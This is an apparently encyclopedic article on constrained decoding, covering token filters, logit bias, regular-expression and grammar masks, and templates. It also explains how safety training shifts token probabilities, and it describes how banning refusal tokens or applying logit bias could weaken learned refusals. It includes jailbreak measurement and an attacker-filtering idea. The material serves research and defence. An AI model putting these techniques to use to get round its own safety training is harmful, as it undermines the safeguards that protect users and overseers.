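# Constrained decoding and the safety training of language models

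## How a language model chooses words and learns to refuse

Constrained decoding is a family of techniques that use rules to limit which words, or pieces of words, a language model can generate next. Programmers use it to make a model write verse in a fixed form, fill in a data record without breaking the format, or produce code with valid syntax. The same kind of rule can exclude the words a model would use to decline a dangerous request. Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make a model decline harmful requests and answer others safely. It changes how probable particular words are, so a rule that overrides those probabilities can undo some of its effect without changing the model.

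### From scores to text

A language model works on tokens, units of text that may be a whole word or part of one, and produces them one at a time. Given the text so far, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook on the field, a function named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. With a temperature setting T, the probability of token i, whose logit is zᵢ, is

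pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Temperature governs how much the gaps between logits count: a T below 1 pushes probability towards the top-scoring token, and a T above 1 spreads it more evenly.

Suppose a company runs a cookery assistant and a user asks it for a poem about rain. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose only three tokens could begin the reply. "Rain" and "Soft" would each start a poem, and "Sorry" would start a refusal, a reply that declines the request.

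| First token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rain" | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| "Soft" | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| "Sorry" | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

Software outside the network then picks one token, a step called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which gives the same reply every time and tends towards generic, repetitive prose. Most systems instead draw a token at random in proportion to its probability, which is called sampling. At T = 1, about nine replies in a hundred would open with "Sorry". The software adds the chosen token to the text, the network computes new logits for the longer text, and the process repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end.

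The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, as the survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) explains. Changing an early token changes the context for all the later ones. Once the model has produced "Rain", it is continuing a poem, and a refusal would have to start partway through a line.

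Sampling from the full vocabulary can spoil sentences with odd tokens. Each one is improbable, but there are so many that together they turn up often enough to cause trouble. Common remedies include top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and nucleus sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a set total. Ordinary decoding thus already discards tokens based on the model's own probabilities, whereas constrained decoding discards them according to an outside rule, however probable they were.

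### How training produces refusals

In pretraining, the network first learns to predict the next token across enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web. Nothing at this stage teaches it to decline anything. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the training with the same objective on requests paired with good answers. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, so reducing the loss raises that probability. When a harmful request is paired with a refusal, the words of the refusal become more probable after requests of that kind.

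Safety training can work with a small number of examples. In a chapter on post-training in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe how Bianchi and colleagues took harmful questions from existing collections, used a language model to paraphrase them and draft safe answers, and checked the answers by hand. Mixing 500 of these examples into a large instruction dataset substantially reduced the harmfulness of the resulting models.

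For preference training, an annotator (a person or another model) only has to mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. For a harmful request, the annotator will often choose the refusal. In one common version, a separate reward model learns to predict these judgements, and its scores then guide further training of the language model. Other methods skip the reward model and adjust the probabilities of the two answers directly. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these techniques, modern models trained this way go through instruction fine-tuning first and then a mixture of the preference-based methods.

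The cookery assistant shows what such training does to the numbers. Say the company wants it to decline poems, and training lifts the logit of "Sorry" from 0 to 5 while the other two stay put. At T = 1 the probability of "Sorry" climbs from 0.090 to 0.936, "Rain" drops from 0.665 to 0.047 and "Soft" from 0.245 to 0.017. Users will now almost always get a refusal. But "Rain" is still 2.7 times as probable as "Soft", exactly as before, and the model can still carry on a poem from either. (Real training changes many weights at once and so moves all the logits, at later positions too. The example isolates one change.)

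The poem survives partly for mathematical reasons. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, because the exponential of a finite number is never zero. Preference training likewise never reduces a whole answer's probability to zero, at least in a widely used form that rewards preferred answers and penalises drift from the original model. Welleck and colleagues give its ideal solution, in which an answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. The factor can be tiny but is always positive, so an answer that was possible before training stays possible after it.

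In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how likely five safety-trained models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters were to begin with a typical refusal when given harmful requests. They computed the probability of each of 22 complete refusal openings and added the figures together. The totals ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 across the models, which leaves between 8% and 48% for all other openings. Some of that remainder must belong to refusals with other wording, so these percentages are upper limits on the probability of a compliant opening.

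A theoretical argument reaches further. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, write a model's output distribution as a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

in which P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the weight of the former. Training can make α very small. They prove that as long as it stays above zero, some prompt exists that makes the model behave like P₋, with a probability that increases with the prompt's length. The proof rests on assumptions that a real model may not meet, chiefly that the two components remain statistically distinguishable however many sentences one draws. It also concerns prompts and has nothing to say about decoding rules. The premise carries over all the same, since weakening a behaviour leaves something for a user to recover, by one route or another.

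Experiments on trained models support the same conclusion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, cites Jain and colleagues' argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses capabilities without removing them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that further training brought refusals by OpenAI's gpt-oss close to zero and could preserve its benchmark capabilities, which would be hard to explain if safety training had erased them.

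Developers can instead keep dangerous material out of pretraining, so that the model never acquires the capability. The same review describes 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues built this way. These models still resisted malicious fine-tuning after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Data filtering is the main exception to the rule that safety measures change probabilities but leave the capability intact. It is expensive and requires access to pretraining.

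### Where safety can sit, and who controls it

Learned refusals are stored in the model's weights, the numbers the network uses to compute its logits. A developer can also build safety into the decoding software, for instance by banning certain tokens, or add checks outside the model that screen requests and answers. These layers can fail separately. Changing the decoding software does not change the weights, so the network computes the same logits and only the selection among them differs. A filter on the finished answer works the same way whether the answer came from ordinary sampling or a constrained decoder.

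An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. The developer does the safety training, but the user can then train the model further, write a new decoding loop and leave out the filters. The developer cannot change or recall a copy once someone has downloaded it.

When people use a model through a provider's interface, the provider keeps the weights, runs the decoding and can screen both requests and answers, but users may supply some of the decoding rules. Welleck and colleagues observed in 2024 that providers increasingly withheld next-token probabilities from users, for practical and security reasons, and offered settings such as temperature instead. They also noted that interfaces often accept a list of banned tokens, or a "logit bias", a number that the software adds to the logit of a token the user names. Some providers' fine-tuning services also let users supply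 training data, although Tian and colleagues point out that the provider still controls the optimisation and can add its own safety objectives.

### Counting harmful answers

To measure how reliably a model refuses, researchers give it a set of harmful requests under the conditions they want to study, and a judge decides whether each answer is harmful. The attack success rate is the fraction of requests that get a harmful answer.

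The definition leaves much unspecified, including the number of attempts per request. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of attacks on safety-trained models and defences against them, distinguishes a rate that averages over several attempts per request from one that counts a request as soon as any attempt succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the first rate would be 10%, but the second would be 65% with ten attempts per request.

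Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat temperature and the decoding scheme as part of the system under test, alongside the model. In an experiment with 100 harmful prompts, they found that the average success rate on a single attempt stayed mostly flat as temperature rose, except at the highest settings, but the success probabilities of individual prompts varied far more. This variation matters for repeated attempts because a prompt that succeeds only occasionally will probably succeed eventually, while retrying doesn't help if a prompt always fails.

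Jailbreak studies also need a judge to decide whether an answer is harmful. Early studies searched answers for typical refusal phrases, a method that *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* criticises for frequent misjudgements. Most studies now use another language model as the judge. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four such judges with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the purpose had a recall of 0.974, meaning that it flagged 97.4% of the answers that the annotators considered harmful, and a precision of 0.835, meaning that the annotators considered 83.5% of the answers it flagged to be harmful. Three small general-purpose models, prompted to act as judges, had similar or better precision (0.81 to 0.94), but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

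In a set with 100 truly harmful answers and the same proportion of harmless ones as Gao's data, the classifier would report about 117 successes and the weakest of the general models about 7. Gao did not tune the judging prompts or test any large commercial model, so the low figures may not reflect current practice. Still, the gap shows that a success rate means little unless the reader knows which judge produced it.

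An answer that doesn't refuse may still be harmless, because it may be vague, wrong or sensibly cautious. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored the same fine-tuned models for both compliance and harmfulness, and the compliance scores were generally higher. Gao likewise cites earlier work in which many apparently successful attacks turned out to be "empty", with no refusal but little real content. A constrained decoding rule that forbids the word "Sorry" will reduce the number of refusals almost by definition, but separate evidence is needed to show whether the text that replaces them could help anyone do harm.

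For these reasons, Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it validly. Rates of 90% in one study and 60% in another may differ because the studies used different requests, numbers of attempts or judges, not because one model is safer. Comparisons within a single study, where only the decoding rule changes, are more reliable.

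Such comparisons can help show how much of a model's safety training still works when the user decides which tokens the model can produce. Ordinary safety tests don't measure this, because they usually let the model use its whole vocabulary.

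## Removing tokens from the vocabulary before each choice

The simplest way to narrow a model's vocabulary is to check every token against a rule and discard the ones that fail before the software draws one. A small program called a filter function takes the text of each token and returns yes or no, depending on whether the token contains the letter "e", for example, or has more than three letters, or rhymes with "rain". Generating text this way can be called "filter-assisted decoding".

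### One filtered step

The model first scores the whole vocabulary as usual. The filter functions then go through the vocabulary and produce a mask, the list of allowed and forbidden tokens for that step. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they again add up to one. Finally it draws a token from those that remain, adds it to the text and starts over. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, give a formula for this step. With pᵢ for the model's own probability of token i, it amounts to

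qᵢ = pᵢ / Z if token i is allowed, and qᵢ = 0 if it is forbidden

where Z is the combined probability of all the allowed tokens. Because the same Z divides every surviving probability, a token that was twice as probable as another before filtering is still twice as probable afterwards.

Suppose the cookery assistant's poem has reached "Rain falls on the", and only four tokens could come next. The table shows their probabilities with no rule, with a filter that removes every token containing "e", and with that filter plus two more, which require an "a" and more than three letters. The logit bias column shows a milder intervention.

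| Next token | No rule | Logit bias of −1 on "street" | No "e" | No "e", an "a", more than three letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "street" | 0.50 | 0.269 | 0 | 0 |
| "roof" | 0.30 | 0.439 | 0.857 | 0 |
| "garden" | 0.15 | 0.219 | 0 | 0 |
| "path" | 0.05 | 0.073 | 0.143 | 1 |

A token has to pass every active filter, so adding a filter can't lengthen the list of allowed tokens. With all three filters active, the probability of "path" rises from 5% to 100%, although the network's score for it hasn't changed. If no token passes, Z is zero and dividing by it is impossible. The software then has to stop or go back and change an earlier token.

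### Shifting a score instead of banning a token

A logit bias keeps every token in the vocabulary and changes only some of the scores. In OpenAI's API, a bias can range from −100 to 100, according to the reference page *Create chat completion*. At a temperature of 1, adding b to a token's logit multiplies its probability by exp(b) before the usual rescaling. A bias of −1 therefore cuts the weight of "street" to 37% of its original value, which produces the figures in the table.

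A bias differs most clearly from a ban when the model strongly favours one token. If "street" had started with a probability of 0.99, a bias of −1 would have lowered it only to 0.97, while a hard ban would still have removed it. A bias of −100 is in practice equivalent to a ban, since the multiplier is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. OpenAI's help page on the setting describes −100 as blocking a token "in most cases".

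A positive bias makes a token more likely, but it is hard to tune because the token's odds grow exponentially with the bias. The same help page describes a microwave recipe site whose owner wants the word "microwave" to appear. A bias of 1 often failed to produce the word, 5 worked, and 10 produced it too often. At a temperature of 1, those biases multiply the token's odds by about 2.7, 148 and 22,000.

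### A writing tool and the books without "e"

Poets and hobbyists used filters early on. *BERTian Poetics* (2021) describes composing verse with masked language models, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text, in any order. One of its examples is a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, made by filtering out every token that contains "a".

In October 2022 Allen Roush and three colleagues presented Constrained Text Generation Studio, a writing assistant that applied the idea to ordinary left-to-right models. It had 21 filters, which users could combine freely. Lexical filters could, for example, ban or require particular letters. A semantic filter used a separate model of word meanings to remove tokens not similar enough to a word the user supplied. Phonetic filters used a pronouncing dictionary to control syllable count, metre and rhyme. Users could let the software sample from the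 remaining tokens or pick the next one themselves from a list. The tool worked with thousands of downloadable models without further training. Roush and colleagues reported that even GPT-2, a small model by later standards, stayed coherent under the three filters in the last column of the table above.

They then tested whether a filter enforces a rule better than training does. The test material was books written without the letter "e": Ernest Vincent Wright's novel *Gadsby*, Georges Perec's *A Void*, and Christian Bök's *Eunoia* minus the chapter that uses "e". They took GPT-2 medium, fine-tuned copies of it on this material for 5 and for 20 epochs (passes through the training text), and measured each version with and without a filter that banned "e".

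| Model | Rule broken, no filter | Rule broken, filter | Perplexity, no filter | Perplexity, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 28.2% | 0% | 237.37 | 211.53 |
| Fine-tuned, 5 epochs | 0.5% | 0% | 78.24 | 77.99 |
| Fine-tuned, 20 epochs | 0.3% | 0% | 75.58 | 75.10 |

Fine-tuning eliminated most violations, but even after 20 epochs, which Roush and colleagues regarded as deliberate overtraining, the model broke the rule 0.3% of the time. Training had only made tokens with an "e" improbable. The filter's score of zero is guaranteed without an experiment, because text built from tokens without an "e" cannot contain one.

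### Why the perplexity had to fall

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to each actual next token. A model that gave each one a probability of 1/100 would have a perplexity of 100.

The test books contain no "e", so the filter never removes the correct token. It only divides that token's probability by Z, and since Z is a sum of some of the probabilities, it can't exceed one. The correct token's probability therefore rises or stays the same at every position. Over the whole text,

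filtered perplexity = unfiltered perplexity × G

where G is the geometric mean of Z across all positions (for n positions, the nth root of the product of the Zs). Perplexity must fall unless the model already gave the banned tokens no probability at all, and softmax rules that out.

Filtering would have lowered any model's perplexity on this material, so the lower perplexities don't show whether filtered prose reads better, although Roush and colleagues presented them as evidence that filtering beats fine-tuning alone. The size of the drop is more informative. Dividing 211.53 by 237.37 gives a G of about 0.89, which means the original GPT-2 typically placed about 11% of its probability on tokens with an "e" while reading text that had none. After 20 epochs, G was about 0.994, so only around 0.6% was left for the filter to remove. These shares can't be compared directly with the 28.2% and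 0.3% in the table, because Roush and colleagues did not define what counted as one mistake.

### Words in pieces

Letters are the easiest to ban, because a letter always falls inside a single token, while a word is often split across several. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), which describes a framework for removing overused phrases from models' writing, gives the example of "catatonic", which a model may produce as "cat" followed by "atonic". A filter that looks for the whole word will then never find it. Banning "cat" stops the word, but also blocks every other word whose first token is "cat".

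Even a short word can be represented by more than one token. According to OpenAI's help page, "time" and "time" with a leading space are separate tokens, so a user who wants to exclude the word has to ban both. Roush and colleagues also noticed in 2022 that models sometimes built a word from fragments when they could have produced it as a single token. Fragments also cause problems for filters on syllables or word length, which treat each token as a complete word even though it may be only part of one.

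They suggested using a vocabulary of whole words instead. Transformer-XL, an earlier model, had a vocabulary of 267,735 entries, more than five times as many as GPT-3, but one that large needs much more memory and computation. Later software has mostly kept word fragments as tokens and changed the rule for blocking them. vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, can ban a word of several tokens by blocking its last token only when the tokens before it match the rest of the word. The mask then depends on the text so far, as it does with templates and grammars.

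Paech and colleagues took a different route. Their sampler lets the model write until a complete unwanted phrase appears, then returns to the token that began the phrase, lowers that token's probability and draws again. The new probability is

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

where s is a strength setting between 0 and 1. At full strength this is effectively a hard ban. At lower settings a word can still get through when there is no good alternative. They describe a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the unwanted list. With s at 0.2, its probability drops from 0.99 to 0.0099, which is still about twenty times that of the next candidate, "Mural". A separate threshold removes candidates that are too far behind the leader, so "tapestry" stays.

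On 1,000 story prompts, another language model rated the writing of Google's gemma-3-12b at 67.8 out of 100 without any bans. When Paech and colleagues banned tokens with a logit bias of −100 to suppress a list of 8,000 unwanted patterns, the rating fell to 28, and the text had heavy repetition, spelling errors and incoherence. The backtracking sampler suppressed the whole list with no loss of quality, but it reduced generation speed by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

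### Other words for the same thing

A filter acts on strings of characters, but the person who sets it usually cares about meaning. OpenAI's help page gives an example where this is convenient. A cook without a pot bans the word "pot", and the recipe may call for a saucepan instead. But for anyone who wants to keep a subject out of the text altogether, such a substitution is a failure, and a longer list of banned words helps only until the model generates a wording that isn't on it.

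Substitution also happens within words. Melcer and colleagues had Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model of about 7 billion parameters, do five small writing tasks while avoiding each of the five vowels in turn. A step-by-step filter kept the forbidden letter out every time, but often by dubious means. When the model had to avoid "i" in instructions for tying a tie, it wrote "unches" for "inches". When it had to avoid "a" in a history of artificial intelligence, it dropped letters from the middle of words and used Cyrillic characters that look like Latin ones. On a scale from 1 to 3 for how well each text respected the spirit of the rule, human raters gave the filtered texts an average of 2.32.

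They also scored general quality from 1 to 5. Filtered texts averaged 3.56 and unfiltered ones 4.68. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 25 texts per method and the scores for filtered texts varied widely.

### What heavy filtering does to a text

The misspellings come from the rescaling step. A filter checks one token at a time, without checking whether a permitted token can lead to sensible text. The software must keep each token it chooses, even if every natural continuation is forbidden.

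Melcer and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that writes two letters, each either A or B with equal probability, under a rule that forbids "AA". Removing "AA" from the set of finished texts would leave AB, BA and BB with a probability of one third each. A step-by-step filter gives AB a probability of one half and the others one quarter each, because half of all texts start with A and the filter forces all of those to continue with B. If the model instead wrote B after A with a probability of only 0.0001, AB should make up about one text in 10,000, but the filter would still produce it half the time, about 5,000 times too often.

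For a text of n tokens, the filtered probability is

Q = P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

where P is the probability under the original model and each Z is the share of probability that survived at that step. Small values of Z inflate Q, so the texts that gain most are those that passed through points where the filter removed nearly everything the model would have written. On Roush's test books this division raised the probability of good prose, because a human author had already found a sensible way around each missing "e". When the model has to find its own way, the division raises the probability of "unches" too.

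Discarding whole texts that break the rule and trying again would avoid the distortion, but the number of attempts grows quickly. If each token has a probability p of breaking the rule, a text of d tokens needs 1 / (1 − p)ᵈ attempts on average. For 200 tokens, that is about 7 attempts when p is 1% and about 1.4 billion when p is 10%. Melcer and colleagues propose a compromise that backtracks a variable distance after each violation. In the vowel test, this method scored 4.52 for quality and called the model about four times per token of finished text.

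In 2022, Roush and colleagues found that heavy filtering could make their models produce gibberish, repetitive text, profanity, computer code and possibly people's personal information. The risk grew with the number of tokens removed and how probable those tokens had been. They didn't report how often such outputs occurred. Their main experiments used GPT-2, which never had the refusal training of later chat models, so the profanity isn't evidence that filtering undoes safety training. The results do show that a filter with a harmless purpose can lead a model to produce text it otherwise rarely would.

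### Filters as a safeguard and as a weapon

Some researchers use the same mechanism to make models safer. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* describes a classifier that estimates, for each candidate token, how safe the complete answer is likely to be if the model chooses it. The software then samples only from tokens whose estimate exceeds a threshold. The threshold also limits how often the filter interferes with answers that would have been safe anyway.

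Roush and colleagues warned that attackers could also use filtering against any model that exposes its full probability distribution before decoding. An attacker who has worked out which outputs they don't want could filter them out, they wrote, and so greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to make the model leak a particular piece of information. Roush and colleagues did not test the idea or mention refusals, although a filter can remove the usual words of a refusal like any other tokens.

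Their condition about full probabilities is stricter than necessary for an interface that accepts a logit bias, because the provider's software applies the bias and the user doesn't need to see the distribution. OpenAI's interface returns the log-probabilities of at most 20 tokens at each position, but it accepts biases on tokens outside that list. Support varies by model. In 2025, Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI models it hosts listed logit bias and token probabilities as unavailable for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. These limits don't apply to open-weight models.

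## Templates, schemas and grammars that decide which tokens are allowed

A ban on the letter "e" applies in the same way at every position in a text, but the tokens a date format allows depend on what comes before them. A hyphen, for example, is wrong at the start of the date, required after the year and wrong again immediately after that. To enforce such a rule, the software has to track what the model has written so far and build a new mask from it at every step, which it then applies as a simple filter would.

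### A date as a state machine

Programmers often describe simple formats with a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns of characters. One for dates might require four digits, a hyphen, two digits, another hyphen and two more digits. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, turn the expression into a finite-state machine, a set of numbered states connected by arrows. Each arrow stands for a character that the pattern accepts at that point, and any other character breaks the rule. For the date pattern, the state is the number of correct characters so far, from 0 to 10, and only state 10 counts as finished.

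Suppose the vocabulary contains eight tokens ("2026", "20", "26", "0", "07", "-", "-1" and "July") and a marker that ends the text. The model might write a date like this:

| Text so far | State | Allowed tokens | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | "2026", "20", "26", "0", "07" | "2026" |
| 2026 | 4 | "-", "-1" | "-1" |
| 2026-1 | 6 | "0" | "0" |
| 2026-10 | 7 | "-", "-1" | "-" |
| 2026-10- | 8 | "20", "26", "0", "07" | "07" |
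| 2026-10-07 | 10 | end marker | end marker |

The mask blocks "July" even if the network gives it most of the probability. In states 6 and 10, the mask allows only one token. Because the token "-1" contains two characters, choosing it after the year also fixes the first digit of the month.

The pattern would also accept 2026-99-99. A stricter expression could limit the month to 01–12, but no expression can check whether a date is the right answer to a question. Willard and Louf asked GPT-2 medium what year the linguist Noam Chomsky was born. Without a constraint, it gave a rambling answer about "1895 in Mille Medad, near Paris". When the rule allowed only "19" followed by two digits, it answered 1952, which had the required format but was still wrong, since Chomsky was born in 1928.

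Finding the allowed tokens is the slow part. The obvious method tests the whole vocabulary at every step, which for GPT-2 means 50,257 tokens. Willard and Louf instead run each token through the finite-state machine from every state once, before generation, and store a list of the tokens allowed in each state. During generation, the software looks up the list for the current state, which takes about the same time however large the vocabulary is. They released the method in Outlines, an open-source library.

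### Nested formats need a stack

JSON, a format that programs commonly use to exchange data, allows lists inside lists to any depth. Every opening bracket needs a closing one, and a machine with a fixed number of states can't count an unlimited number of open brackets. Program code has the same problem with parentheses and blocks.

These formats need a context-free grammar, whose rules can refer to one another and to themselves. Two rules are enough for nested lists of numbers:

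- a value is a number or a list;
- a list is an opening bracket, one or more values separated by commas, and a closing bracket.

A parser is a program that checks text against a grammar. One common design, the pushdown automaton, adds a stack to the state machine. When a list begins, the parser puts a note on the stack recording where to resume, and it removes the note when that list closes. After "[[4, 5" the stack holds notes for two unfinished lists, so a closing bracket is allowed but the end marker isn't. Once both lists close, the stack is empty and the text can end.

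A schema restricts a format for a particular purpose. For example, a schema written in JSON Schema, the usual notation for JSON, could require every book review to have a "title" containing text and a "rating" containing a whole number from 1 to 5. The software converts the schema into a grammar, or into a regular expression if the nesting has a fixed depth, and masks the tokens it doesn't allow.

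A schema can leave the model a lot of freedom in one field and almost none in the next. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *XGrammar*, observe that masks tend to allow nearly every token inside quoted text and almost none at most other points. A model with no information about a book could write "I don't know this one" in the title field, but it has to give a number in the rating field.

### Templates with gaps

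Some tools let an author write most of the output in advance and leave gaps for the model. *Prompting Is Programming* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2022) introduced one such tool, LMQL, short for Language Model Query Language. An LMQL program is mostly ordinary text, with a name in square brackets wherever the model should write. The software gives the model everything before the gap, lets it generate until a stopping rule applies, stores the result under that name and moves on to the next fixed text. Putting the name in curly brackets later in the program inserts the stored result again.

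In LMQL, the programmer lists the rules for each gap in the template separately. A rule may require the answer to come from a list, stay under a certain number of words or end at a particular phrase. LMQL translates these rules into a token mask at each step, so the programmer doesn't have to think about tokens. Programs can also contain loops and conditions, so one answer can determine what the model has to write next.

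Guidance, a library that began at Microsoft, offers much the same in Python. Its tutorial, *Introduction to guidance*, describes the function "gen", which fills a gap, and the function "select", which restricts the model to a list of options.

With either tool, an author could write a template for book reviews. In this invented result, the model chose the words in bold and the author supplied the rest:

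> Book: *Emma*. Rating: **4** out of 5. The best thing about this book is **how often its clever heroine is wrong**. I would recommend it to **anyone who enjoys village gossip**.

The rating gap accepts only the numbers 1 to 5. The next gap ends at a full stop and holds at most twelve words. The program begins the last sentence with "I would recommend it to" if the rating is 3 or more, and with "It might have been better with" if it is lower.

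The author wrote 18 of the 31 words in this review, counting the numerals, and only the bold type shows which ones. The network receives the review so far as a single sequence of tokens, with nothing marking the author's words. If the model had given the book a 1, it would still have had to continue from "The best thing about this book is", and the most likely continuation is praise. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that constraints can make a model generate text that it would never have explored without them, and that this can improve accuracy when an author uses it well.

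The "4" depends on both the author's choice of the five options and the model's choice among them. Suppose that before masking, the model gave a probability of 2% to "4", 2% to the other four ratings combined, and 96% to sentences such as "I haven't read it". After masking, "4" has a probability of 50% and looks like a clear favourite.

Templates also save computation. According to *Using Grammar Masking to Ensure Syntactic Validity in LLM-based Modeling Tasks* (2024), Guidance converts a template into a tree and adds any forced text to the output without calling the model. When the model picks from a list, the rest of an option is also forced once the other options are ruled out. In the tutorial's example, the model chooses between "SEARCH" and "RESPOND" by generating only the first token of "SEARCH", and the software supplies the rest of the word. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reported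 that LMQL cut costs by 26% to 85% on pay-per-use services, while accuracy on their test tasks stayed the same or improved.

### Tokens that cross boundaries

Parsers usually work on symbols such as names, numbers and brackets, which a separate program called a lexer picks out from the characters. A language model's tokens don't follow these divisions. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, call this mismatch the main source of complexity in the field. In an example from Willard and Louf, a model writing a Python function has reached "def f". A conventional lexer would report a finished name, "f", but the next token may be "oo(", which completes the name "foo" and also opens the brackets. The masking software has to allow for a single token doing both.

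A similar problem arises where an author's text ends and the model's begins. GPT-2 has one token for "fine" and another, far more common, for "fine" with a space in front. *Token healing*, a page in Guidance's documentation, gives the example of the prompt "This is a ", which ends with a space. The model can then continue only with the rarer token, in a sequence that hardly ever occurred in its training text. The remedy is to remove one or more tokens from the end of the prompt before generation starts and require the new text to begin with the removed characters. This lets the model produce the space and the word as a single token, as it normally would.

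The effect is visible in the output of another example from the documentation, where the prompt ends with the colon in a web address. GPT-2 has a single token for a colon followed by two slashes, so a separate colon token suggests that no slashes follow. Without token healing, the model added a space after the colon.

Token healing repairs only the places where fixed text meets generated text. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) also deals with boundaries inside the grammar. When models write JSON, they often produce a space and a quotation mark as one token. The grammar treats these as two symbols, so a checker that accepts only one symbol at a time forbids the token, even though the resulting text would be valid. In the paper's example, the model inserted a tab instead and then wrote a different record.

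The paper that introduced DOMINO calls a constrained decoding method "minimally invasive" if, for any prompt, the constrained model can still generate every valid output the unconstrained model could have generated. DOMINO prepares a tree for each position the lexer can be in. Each branch is a sequence of grammar symbols and holds the tokens that would produce that sequence. During generation, the parser removes the branches that the grammar does not allow at that point, and the tokens on the remaining branches form the mask. To save time, DOMINO can also check the model's preferred token first and compute the full mask only if that token is invalid.

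They tested Mistral 7B on 400 mathematical word problems, with answers in JSON and five worked examples in each prompt.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 41.5% |
| DOMINO, full tree | 41.8% |
| Guidance, grammar with flexible spacing | 40.3% |
| llama.cpp, built-in grammar | 37.5% |
| Guidance, fixed template | 34.5% |
| DOMINO, one symbol at a time | 30.8% |

DOMINO solved about one more problem in 400 than the model did with no constraint, which is too small a difference to count as an improvement. The crudest checker solved about 43 fewer than the unconstrained model. It required the same kind of JSON as DOMINO, and its mask differed only in excluding tokens that cross symbol boundaries. A rule that seems to concern only punctuation and spacing can therefore affect a model's accuracy at arithmetic.

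Minimal invasiveness protects only outputs that the grammar allows. If the model would have replied in prose that it couldn't answer, and the grammar doesn't allow prose, even a perfect implementation has to block that reply.

### Masks in microseconds

Willard and Louf's stored lists work because a regular expression has finitely many states. With a full grammar, the mask can depend on everything in the stack, which can grow without limit, so nobody can prepare every mask in advance. The alternative is to check the whole vocabulary at each step, but modern vocabularies are large (Llama 3.1's has about 128,000 tokens).

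Dong and colleagues found that most of this checking is unnecessary. Inside a quoted string, the token "cat" is valid no matter how many lists surround the string, but a token made of two closing brackets is valid only if at least two lists are open. Their software, XGrammar, checks all the tokens like "cat" before generation, stores the results, and consults the stack only for the rest. With Llama 3.1 and a JSON grammar, 1,134 tokens needed the stack, fewer than 1% of the vocabulary. Working out in advance what could follow each grammar rule reduced the number to 120.

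XGrammar also runs on the CPU while the GPU calculates the model's scores. It took less than 40 microseconds per token for JSON and less than 200 for XML and a simplified Python. In a complete serving system with Llama 3.1 8B, enforcing a JSON schema raised the time per token from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds for single requests, and from 9.0 to 9.2 milliseconds when the system handled 16 requests at once.

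The constraint also raised the share of syntactically correct answers from 62% to 100% on a set of function-calling tasks, in which the model has to write JSON that another program will execute. Without the constraint, the model often added explanations around the data or used the wrong type of value. An explanation is an error when the program expects only JSON, and the mask prevents it along with the other errors.

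llguidance, which Microsoft Research developed between 2023 and 2025, speeds up the checks in another way. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same opening characters share a branch, so a single invalid character eliminates the whole branch. Its lexer also does most of the work. The Guidance project, which maintains the software, puts the parser's share at 0.1% to 1% of token checks. The LLGuidance package documentation gives an average of about 50 microseconds per token for a vocabulary of 128,000. The slowest masks take much longer, up to 20 milliseconds on a collection of JSON schemas according to the documentation of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers that can use llguidance as an option.

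Both sets of figures come from the software's own developers, and the results depend on the grammar. In a rival team's test of tool-calling formats, an older version of llguidance took about 250 microseconds per token with one format and over 1,000 with another.

### Everyday use in 2025 and 2026

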